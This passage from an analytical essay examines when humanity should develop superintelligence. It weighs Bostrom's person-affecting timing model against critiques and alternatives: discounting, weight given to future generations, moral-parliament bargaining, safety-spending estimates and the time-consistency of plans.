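This matters because the best date depends on how many people die in the next decade or two, and hardly at all on how many die in the 2080s. If the death rate stayed at 0.75%, the risk threshold in the worked example would be about 6% instead of 18.6%, and the best wait for existing people would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. Their death rate would rise as they grew older, so the best wait is probably between those two figures. Even 20 years is much shorter than 37.7, so the person-affecting view still favours an earlier transition, though by a smaller margin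 than the simple model suggests.

The even spread of deaths also hides a conflict between age groups. Under the constant-rate formula, the best wait is about four months for someone with ten years left to live, 4.3 years for someone with 20, and 12.7 years for someone with 60. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has reason to wait even longer, because her death rate is already as low as the one Bostrom assumes after success. If she wants only a longer life of the same quality, she loses almost nothing by waiting another decade.

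### Caution and priority for the worse off

Many people would value the first extra decades of a very long life more than the later ones. Bostrom allows for this by making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a figure from studies of how people value extra years of life. Someone with these preferences would risk immediate death to double her remaining life only if the chance of success were at least 60%. This adjustment lowers the now-or-never limit for a life of 1,400 years from 97% to about 93%.

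The effect on the date is modest. In Bostrom's example with doubled quality, a ρ of 3%, a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10%, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 25% to 21%.

Even this may overstate the effect of caution. The formula averages over ordinary deaths before it applies the utility function, so it treats people as cautious about dying in a failed transition but not about dying before it happens. With equal quality and no time preference, caution then moves the best date from 9.4 to about 11.7 years away. If the function applies instead to the actual length of each person's life, people are also cautious about dying while they wait, and the best date is about 9.5 years away.

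Priority for the worse off means giving extra weight to benefits for them. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the poor have less to lose and more to gain, and because the old and the sick do not have time to wait for a safer launch. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

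The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If people are badly off because they have few years left, the old deserve extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If they are badly off because they have lived only a short time, the young deserve extra weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doubts that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

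He accepts that the best date would be much later if life beyond about 70 added little value, because old people would then have little to gain and young people would have a lot to lose. But he thinks people find that assumption plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

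Bostrom judges who is badly off by what would happen without superintelligence. The case for speed is weaker if we judge by how lives actually turn out, because after a failed launch the people with the shortest lives would be young children. Someone who prioritizes avoiding very short lives therefore has a strong reason to want a lower risk before launching.

### Do existing people care only about themselves?

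In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the calculation covers only how long and how well people live, and leaves out most of what they want. For example, he is alive now and cares about future generations, but the model does not count that preference. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000.

Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man may want an earlier one for his parents' sake. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Concern for people not yet born mostly favours waiting, so it does not cancel out in the same way.

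One reader calculated how much a little concern for later generations would matter. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and there is no time preference, the best date for existing people is eight months away and gives them an average of 1,120 years of life. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations, leaving about 1,008 years, they could wait about 11 years, which would lower the transition risk from 18.6% to 6.3%. With the 50% starting risk of the worked example, the same sacrifice would move the date from 9.4 to 19.6 years away.

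It is hard to say how many people would make that sacrifice. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people centuries from now, and often leave them large debts. A critic replied that caring less about later people is very different from not minding whether there are any. He suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He expected them to call it a catastrophe, but if only the welfare of existing people counts, it would be bad only for its effects on them.

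Another reader cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly about extinction did not find it uniquely bad. But people can think extinction is very bad without thinking it uniquely bad, and they can have few children and still want humanity to continue. The evidence suggests that people care less about later generations than longtermists would like, but it doesn't suggest that they don't care at all. The sacrifice in the reader's calculation would require only moderate concern.

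### Does the choice of standard decide the answer?

Several readers complained that the conclusion follows almost trivially from counting only existing people. One argued that, by this standard, earlier generations should have risked everything for very slim chances of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago.

That objection has force against the now-or-never calculation. By that calculation, people in 1800 with no hope of better odds in their lifetimes should have accepted a 96% risk of extinction for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. Under the timing model, they should have waited if the odds were improving quickly, but the model gives no weight to the fact that everyone alive today exists because people then did not take that risk.

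The charge is less fair to the rest of the paper. The standard explains most of the gap between 9.4 and 37.7 years, but the best date for existing people still ranges from today to several decades away, depending on the starting risk and the speed of safety progress. Haggstrom is right that some cases favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk, but with equal quality and no time preference this happens only when safety is improving extremely slowly or not at all. If safety improves at 1% a year, existing people should wait more than 30 years before launching at that starting risk.

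Bostrom replied that the title of his paper states the restriction and that the person-affecting view is only one part of his more complex ethical position. He compares it to a group of members in a "moral parliament", where different theories share influence over a decision. Some of his earlier papers, including "Astronomical Waste", worked out the implications of the impersonal view in the same way.

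Haggstrom finds this kind of defence too convenient and calls it a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the impersonal one until later. When a reader raised a similar worry, Bostrom conceded that people may well quote the paper carelessly.

The paper gives critics some grounds for complaint. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only if we ignore people who don't exist yet. Failed surgery doesn't prevent future generations from being born, but superintelligence that killed everyone would. Bostrom does write that his models don't by themselves support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire.

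Haggstrom also faults the paper for not mentioning consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be asking too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence. When a reader complained that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient, Bostrom answered that one can study how a choice affects people without saying who should make it. This is true, but it means a date can be best for existing people on average even if no one has the right to impose it on them.

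### People born during the wait

If the population stays constant and 2.5% of people die each year, about a fifth of the people alive at a transition 9.4 years from now will be children born during the wait. A planner who counts only people alive today would give no weight to the 18.6% risk that these children die.

Recalculating the best date each year for the people then alive doesn't postpone the transition indefinitely, although one reader suspected it would. Suppose the best delay today is three years, and next year's population also has 40 years left on average. A year of safety work will have lowered the risk while the threshold stays the same, so the people alive next year should wait only two more years, until the same date.

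With realistic death rates, the plan would be delayed a little. Today's people will die at a higher rate as they age, but births keep the population younger, so the people alive in ten years should be more patient than the survivors from today's population. The delay still wouldn't be endless, because if the population's death rate stayed near 0.75%, each new population would favour going ahead about 20 years from now. Bostrom sees a danger of endless delay if the decision always rests with people who are neither very old nor very sick, since each new group might prefer to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single actor or an international body controlled the timing.

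Whether these children count depends on the version of the person-affecting view:

- *Presentism* counts only people who exist at the time of the choice. It excludes the children when people first make the plan, but includes them if people reconsider after their birth.
- *Necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. If the choice is between a transition today and one in ten years, it excludes children born in the next decade, because a failure today would prevent their births. If the choice is between 20 and 30 years from now, it includes most of those born in the next 20 years.
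- *Actualism* counts everyone who ever actually exists. It includes the children if the wait takes place, but not if an early transition fails and they are never born. Whose interests matter then depends on the choice they are supposed to guide.

Many people hold the less technical view that failing to create a child harms nobody, but that once a child is born, her life matters as much as anyone else's. Counting children this way leaves the best date in the simple model at 9.4 years. They face the same yearly death rate as everyone else and would gain the same 1,400 years, so they add equally to both sides of the comparison.

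The best date changes a great deal if births before the transition can make up for deaths. Suppose a planner adds up the welfare of everyone born before the transition and ignores anyone born later. Waiting then no longer reduces the number of people who would benefit, so extinction is the only hazard that matters, and the best date is about 50 years away. But this planner treats a newborn as compensation for someone who has died, and rejecting that exchange is one of the main reasons for holding a person-affecting view.

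## Giving future people partial weight

In the worked example, the best wait is a little over nine years if people not yet born get no weight and 37.7 years if they get full weight. Many people accept neither weighting. They think the end of humanity would be very bad, but they wouldn't ask everyone now alive to give up a cure for ageing to make it slightly less likely.

A planner can give future people partial weight in at least four ways, which lead to quite different dates. She can count each future person as a fixed fraction, w, of a living one. She can give people less weight the later they are born. If she is unsure whether the person-affecting or the impersonal view is right, she can weight each view by its probability. Or she can choose the date that representatives of the two views would agree on if they held seats in a parliament and bargained.

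### Adding the two groups' stakes together

Suppose success would be worth so much to both groups that life before the transition hardly affects the calculation. Let E be the value that people now alive would get from a successful transition today, and F the value that future people would get, after multiplying by w. Waiting reduces E by 2.5% a year, because people die, and F by 0.1% a year, because humanity may go extinct. The amounts still at stake at date t are

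E(t) = E × e^(−0.025t) and F(t) = F × e^(−0.001t)

and the expected value of a transition at that date is (1 − p(t)) × [E(t) + F(t)].

Per year of further waiting, the planner loses (1 − p) × [0.025·E(t) + 0.001·F(t)] and gains r·p × [E(t) + F(t)] from the fall in risk. Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

p* = B/(B + r), where B = [0.025·E(t) + 0.001·F(t)] / [E(t) + F(t)]

B is the average yearly loss from delay, with each group's loss weighted by the value that group has at stake on the launch date.

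Eight billion people with 1,400 years each have about 1.1 × 10¹³ life-years at stake. If the future would contain 10¹⁸ life-years, equivalent to a population of ten billion lasting 100 million years, giving each future life-year a weight of about one in 100,000 makes the two stakes equal. If they are equal on the launch date, B is 1.3% and the threshold is about 11%. A risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year reaches that threshold after 14.4 years. If the stakes are equal today instead, deaths during the wait shift the balance towards future people, and the best date is 16 years away.

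| Weight on each future person | Best date | Transition risk on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 years | 19.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.9 years | 17.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15.5 years | 9.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30.2 years | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.7 years | 1.04% |
| 1 in 100 | 37.6 years | 0.95% |
| 1 | 37.7 years | 0.94% |

If a future person counts a hundredth as much as a living one, the best date is only about five weeks earlier than if they count equally. The best date falls clearly between the dates for no weight and equal weight only when future people's weight is between about a millionth and a thousandth.

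That range also depends on how large the future will be. The weight that makes the stakes equal is about one in ten if the future would contain only 10¹⁴ life-years, and about one in 100 billion if it would be a million times larger than assumed. A planner therefore can't choose w on ethical grounds and expect a moderate date to follow. A longtermist would say this is right, because even slight concern for each person adds up when there are enough people. But choosing a small w to protect the living from that conclusion will usually give them little protection.

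The best date can also change abruptly if safety improves slowly. Suppose the risk falls by only 1% a year. If the two groups have equal stakes today, the planner should go ahead immediately, at a risk of 50%. If future people have twice as much at stake, she should wait about 139 years. After a few decades, most of the people who wanted an early date have died, and further delay does little harm. But the long wait improves the expected value by only about 3.5%, so she has little reason to insist on it.

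### Weights that fall with date of birth

A planner may feel closer to people born in 2050 than to people born in 2500 and still think every year of a person's life matters equally. She then needs one rate for comparing people born at different times and another, ρ, for comparing years within a life.

*Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (Calvo and Obstfeld, 1988) studies economies in which people of different ages are alive at the same time. For one utilitarian way of adding up welfare, it divides the planner's problem into choosing how much society should consume at each date and choosing how to share that consumption among the people then alive. Distribution between old and young can therefore be decided separately from how much to leave for later.

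Suppose in the timing model that everyone now alive has full weight, and that a later person's weight falls at a constant rate for each year until their birth. Also suppose that births replace ordinary deaths and continue at the same yearly number after a success, that success ends the risk of extinction, and that everyone who reaches the better state gains 1,400 years. The next table compares the best dates under these assumptions with the best dates under pure time preference at the same rate and a very large prize.

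| Yearly rate | Weight depends on date of birth | Weight depends on date of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.3 years | 31.2 years |
| 1% | 17.7 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% | 12.5 years | 7.5 years |
| No upper limit | 9.1 years | Now |

The two kinds of weight give nearly the same date at low rates but different dates at high rates, because a birth-date weight never reduces the value of a living person's later years. Even a planner who ignored everyone born after today would wait 9.1 years for the sake of the living, whereas a planner with a high enough ρ would not wait at all. Birth-date weights are therefore a better fit than a positive ρ when the reason for discounting is closeness between generations, as Mogensen's is.

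Growiec and Prettner use another kind of partial weight, based on the number of people. Their parameter θ runs from 0, for a planner who cares about average welfare in each period, to 1, for one who cares about total welfare. If the population grows by 1%, the weight on welfare in that period rises by about θ%. Even a planner with a θ of zero gives full weight to the average welfare of a generation not yet born. With a constant population, θ makes no difference, and the best date for a very large prize remains 37.7 years away.

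### Uncertainty between views, and bargaining

A planner who is unsure whether future people count can multiply the value each view gives an outcome by her confidence in that view, and add the results. Both views count the living in full, but only the impersonal view counts future people. If she measures everything in life-years, a 1% credence in the impersonal view has the same effect as putting a weight of one in 100 on future people. She would still wait 37.6 years, even though she is 99% sure that future people don't count.

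She could instead adjust the scales so that a successful transition today would be equally valuable on both views. Her credences would then affect the date much more. But she would need an independent reason for choosing that scale, as with uncertainty about ρ.

Bargaining doesn't require a common scale. In a moral parliament, each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates negotiate. The Nash bargaining solution is one way to model the outcome. It is the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal, with each gain raised to a power that reflects that side's bargaining strength.

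Suppose that without a deal there would be no transition, and that both prizes are very large. The existing people's side then gains an amount proportional to (1 − p) × e^(−0.025t), and the future people's side an amount proportional to (1 − p) × e^(−0.001t). If the existing people's side has a share a of the bargaining power, maximising the product gives the same threshold as before, with

B = a × 2.5% + (1 − a) × 0.1%

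The size of the prizes no longer affects which date is best, because making the future a million times larger multiplies one side's gain by the same factor at every date. With equal power, B is 1.3%, the threshold is about 11%, and the best date is 14.4 years away.

| Credence or bargaining share of the person-affecting view | Equal scales, values added | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.1 years | 9.9 years |
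| 50% | 16.0 years | 14.4 years |
| 10% | 30.2 years | 26.3 years |

Bargaining also avoids the sudden jump when safety improves by 1% a year. If the future people's side has twice as much bargaining power as the living people's side, the best date is 5.6 years away instead of 139. The living people's side has less at stake as its members die, but it keeps its share of the bargaining power.

The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the side representing existing people could go ahead after 9.1 years anyway, it would have no reason to accept a later date unless the other side offered something in return, such as more medical research. That could benefit both sides, because the living lose less by waiting when death rates are lower.

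Another way to keep a vast future from dominating the decision is to put an upper limit on its value. Suppose a planner holds that losing all future generations, however many there would be, is at most as bad as everyone now alive losing the prize. If the future is large enough to reach that limit, her best date is 16 years away. The best date is 20.2 years away if the limit is twice as high, and 30.8 years away if it is ten times as high. This approach suits someone who cares that humanity continues but doesn't count future lives one by one. It has a drawback that longtermists also see in a positive ρ, which is that once a future is long enough to reach the limit, the planner sees no value in making it a thousand times longer.

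### How much safety the living would pay for

These compromises matter less if people alive today already have strong reasons to make the transition safe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of income people should spend on reducing its danger, so his model doesn't determine the best date for the transition.

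In the model, a representative person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, then faces a one-time risk of extinction. The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would cut it by a quarter, and no amount of spending can cut it by more than half. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and discounts later welfare by about 1% a year.

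At the best level of spending, the share going to safety relative to the share going to consumption equals the product of three quantities:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Even if effectiveness is only 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of 180 mean that people should spend 1.8% of income on safety (0.01 × 1% × 180).

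When only existing people count, the best level of spending in the full calculation is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then adds modest altruism by including a future population the same size as the present one and valuing each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average person today. This triples the total value at stake. Spending rises to 29.5% of GDP, but the remaining risk falls only to 0.56%, because it can never go below 0.5% and each further reduction costs more than the last.

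Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. When only existing people counted, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, typically where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. With modest altruism, the average rose to 18.4% and the proportion with no spending fell to 15%. Raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10% increased the average slightly more than altruism did, to 20.7%, even with no weight on future people. The case for some spending is therefore fairly strong, but the exact percentages depend on guesses about how much spending would reduce the risk.

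If future people have twice as much at stake as the living, as in Jones's altruistic case, the best date in the timing model moves from 9.1 to 20.2 years away. Modest altruism can also affect timing substantially, provided that the total weight it gives future people is limited.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar case using the methods governments already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider a decade-long package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost the United States less than $400 billion, and they expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

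With a world population below nine billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the government's range, and discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

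The weakest figure is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley base on judgement rather than measurement. On these assumptions, the package would have to reduce the risk by nearly 0.08 points to pay for itself through benefits to living Americans. But the other assumptions are deliberately conservative. With the 0.5-point reduction that they think more realistic, a value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits to all Americans are more than twenty times the costs.

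Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for a policy based on this kind of cost-benefit analysis. They argue that a policy that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. One critic replied that many moral views, not only longtermism, treat it as especially bad for a generation to bring humanity to an end. Shulman and Thornley leave room for that concern by proposing that governments also fund things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay. The public would then in effect decide how much weight future people get.

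Shulman and Thornley also argue that their policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one. This is more plausible for spending than for timing. In the worked example, the best date for the living leaves a transition risk of about 19%, while the best date for humanity leaves less than 1%. Money spent on safety protects both groups, but people alive today lose years of life if the transition is delayed. Shulman and Thornley list missed cures among the burdens that very cautious regulation could impose.

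Spending can still reduce the disagreement if it speeds up safety work. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best dates for the living and for humanity are almost 29 years apart. If the risk halves every year, the best dates are 3.8 and 8.4 years away, less than five years apart. Both groups also face a much lower risk at their preferred dates. People who can't agree on how much future generations count may therefore find it easier to agree on a safety budget.

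### Does a mixed planner keep to its plan?

A plan is time-consistent if a planner who has learned nothing new still wants to follow it when the time comes. Calvo and Obstfeld show that some ways of adding up welfare lead to plans that fail this test, for reasons that Robert Strotz first discussed in 1956. The relative weights on later outcomes change as time passes, so the planner comes to prefer a different plan.

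Partial weight can fail in this way because the group of existing people changes over time. Suppose living and future people have equal stakes today, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The planner intends to wait 16 years, assuming that many of today's people will have died by then, so that those who remain have less at stake and sacrifice less by waiting longer. But if she redefines existing people each year, children born during the wait move from partial to full weight. With a constant population, the stakes of the living return to their original level every year. She then goes ahead when the risk reaches 11%, after 14.4 years, more than a year and a half earlier than planned.

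The gap can be far larger when safety improves slowly. In the case with 1% progress and twice as much at stake for future people, the planner intends to wait 139 years. If she updates who counts as an existing person each year, she goes ahead after 5.6 years, at a risk of 47%. Foreseeing the change wouldn't help her unless she could bind her successors. An elected government would face this problem, since each new parliament represents the people alive at the time.

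Resetting the weights each year can delay the transition as well as bring it forward. If the weights fall by 1% for each year until birth, the plan is to wait 17.7 years. Resetting them extends the wait to 18.5 years, because people not yet born also move closer to full weight, and they favour waiting.

In a 1985 working paper, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, Calvo and Obstfeld suggested restrictions on social preferences that avoid inconsistent plans. One rule that works here fixes each person's weight by date of birth, for the living as well as the unborn. If the weight falls by 1% with each later year of birth, the best date is 15.8 years away and doesn't move as time passes. A ρ of 1% gives the same date, which fits their finding that a consistent planner of this kind makes an economy behave much like the standard growth model. An awkward implication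 of the rule is that a 70-year-old counts twice as much as a newborn.

The bargain between the two views is also stable if their shares of power don't change. Each new parliament would agree on the same 11% threshold, so the planned date, 14.4 years away, would not move.

Hyperbolic discounting causes a different kind of inconsistency. People who discount hyperbolically give much less weight to tomorrow than to today, but distinguish far less between two dates in the distant future. Bostrom compares this to someone who resolves to swim but won't step into the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain that reluctance. A society might likewise agree on a launch date, prefer to wait when the day comes, and repeat this indefinitely. An uncertain hazard also produces a declining discount rate, but it doesn't give the planner this reason to change her mind.

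How likely this is depends on how unpleasant the launch would be. Suppose safety has stopped improving at a risk of 10%, and only the living count. With a prize of 1,400 years, each person loses about 30 days of expected life by waiting one more day. Someone who gives everything after today half weight counts that loss as 15 days. But waiting only moves her dread of the launch to tomorrow, where it also gets half weight, so she is spared only half of it. She would go ahead unless the dread was worse than losing about 30 days of life. If it was worse than that, and just as strong each morning, she would put off the launch every day while still believing that it should happen soon.
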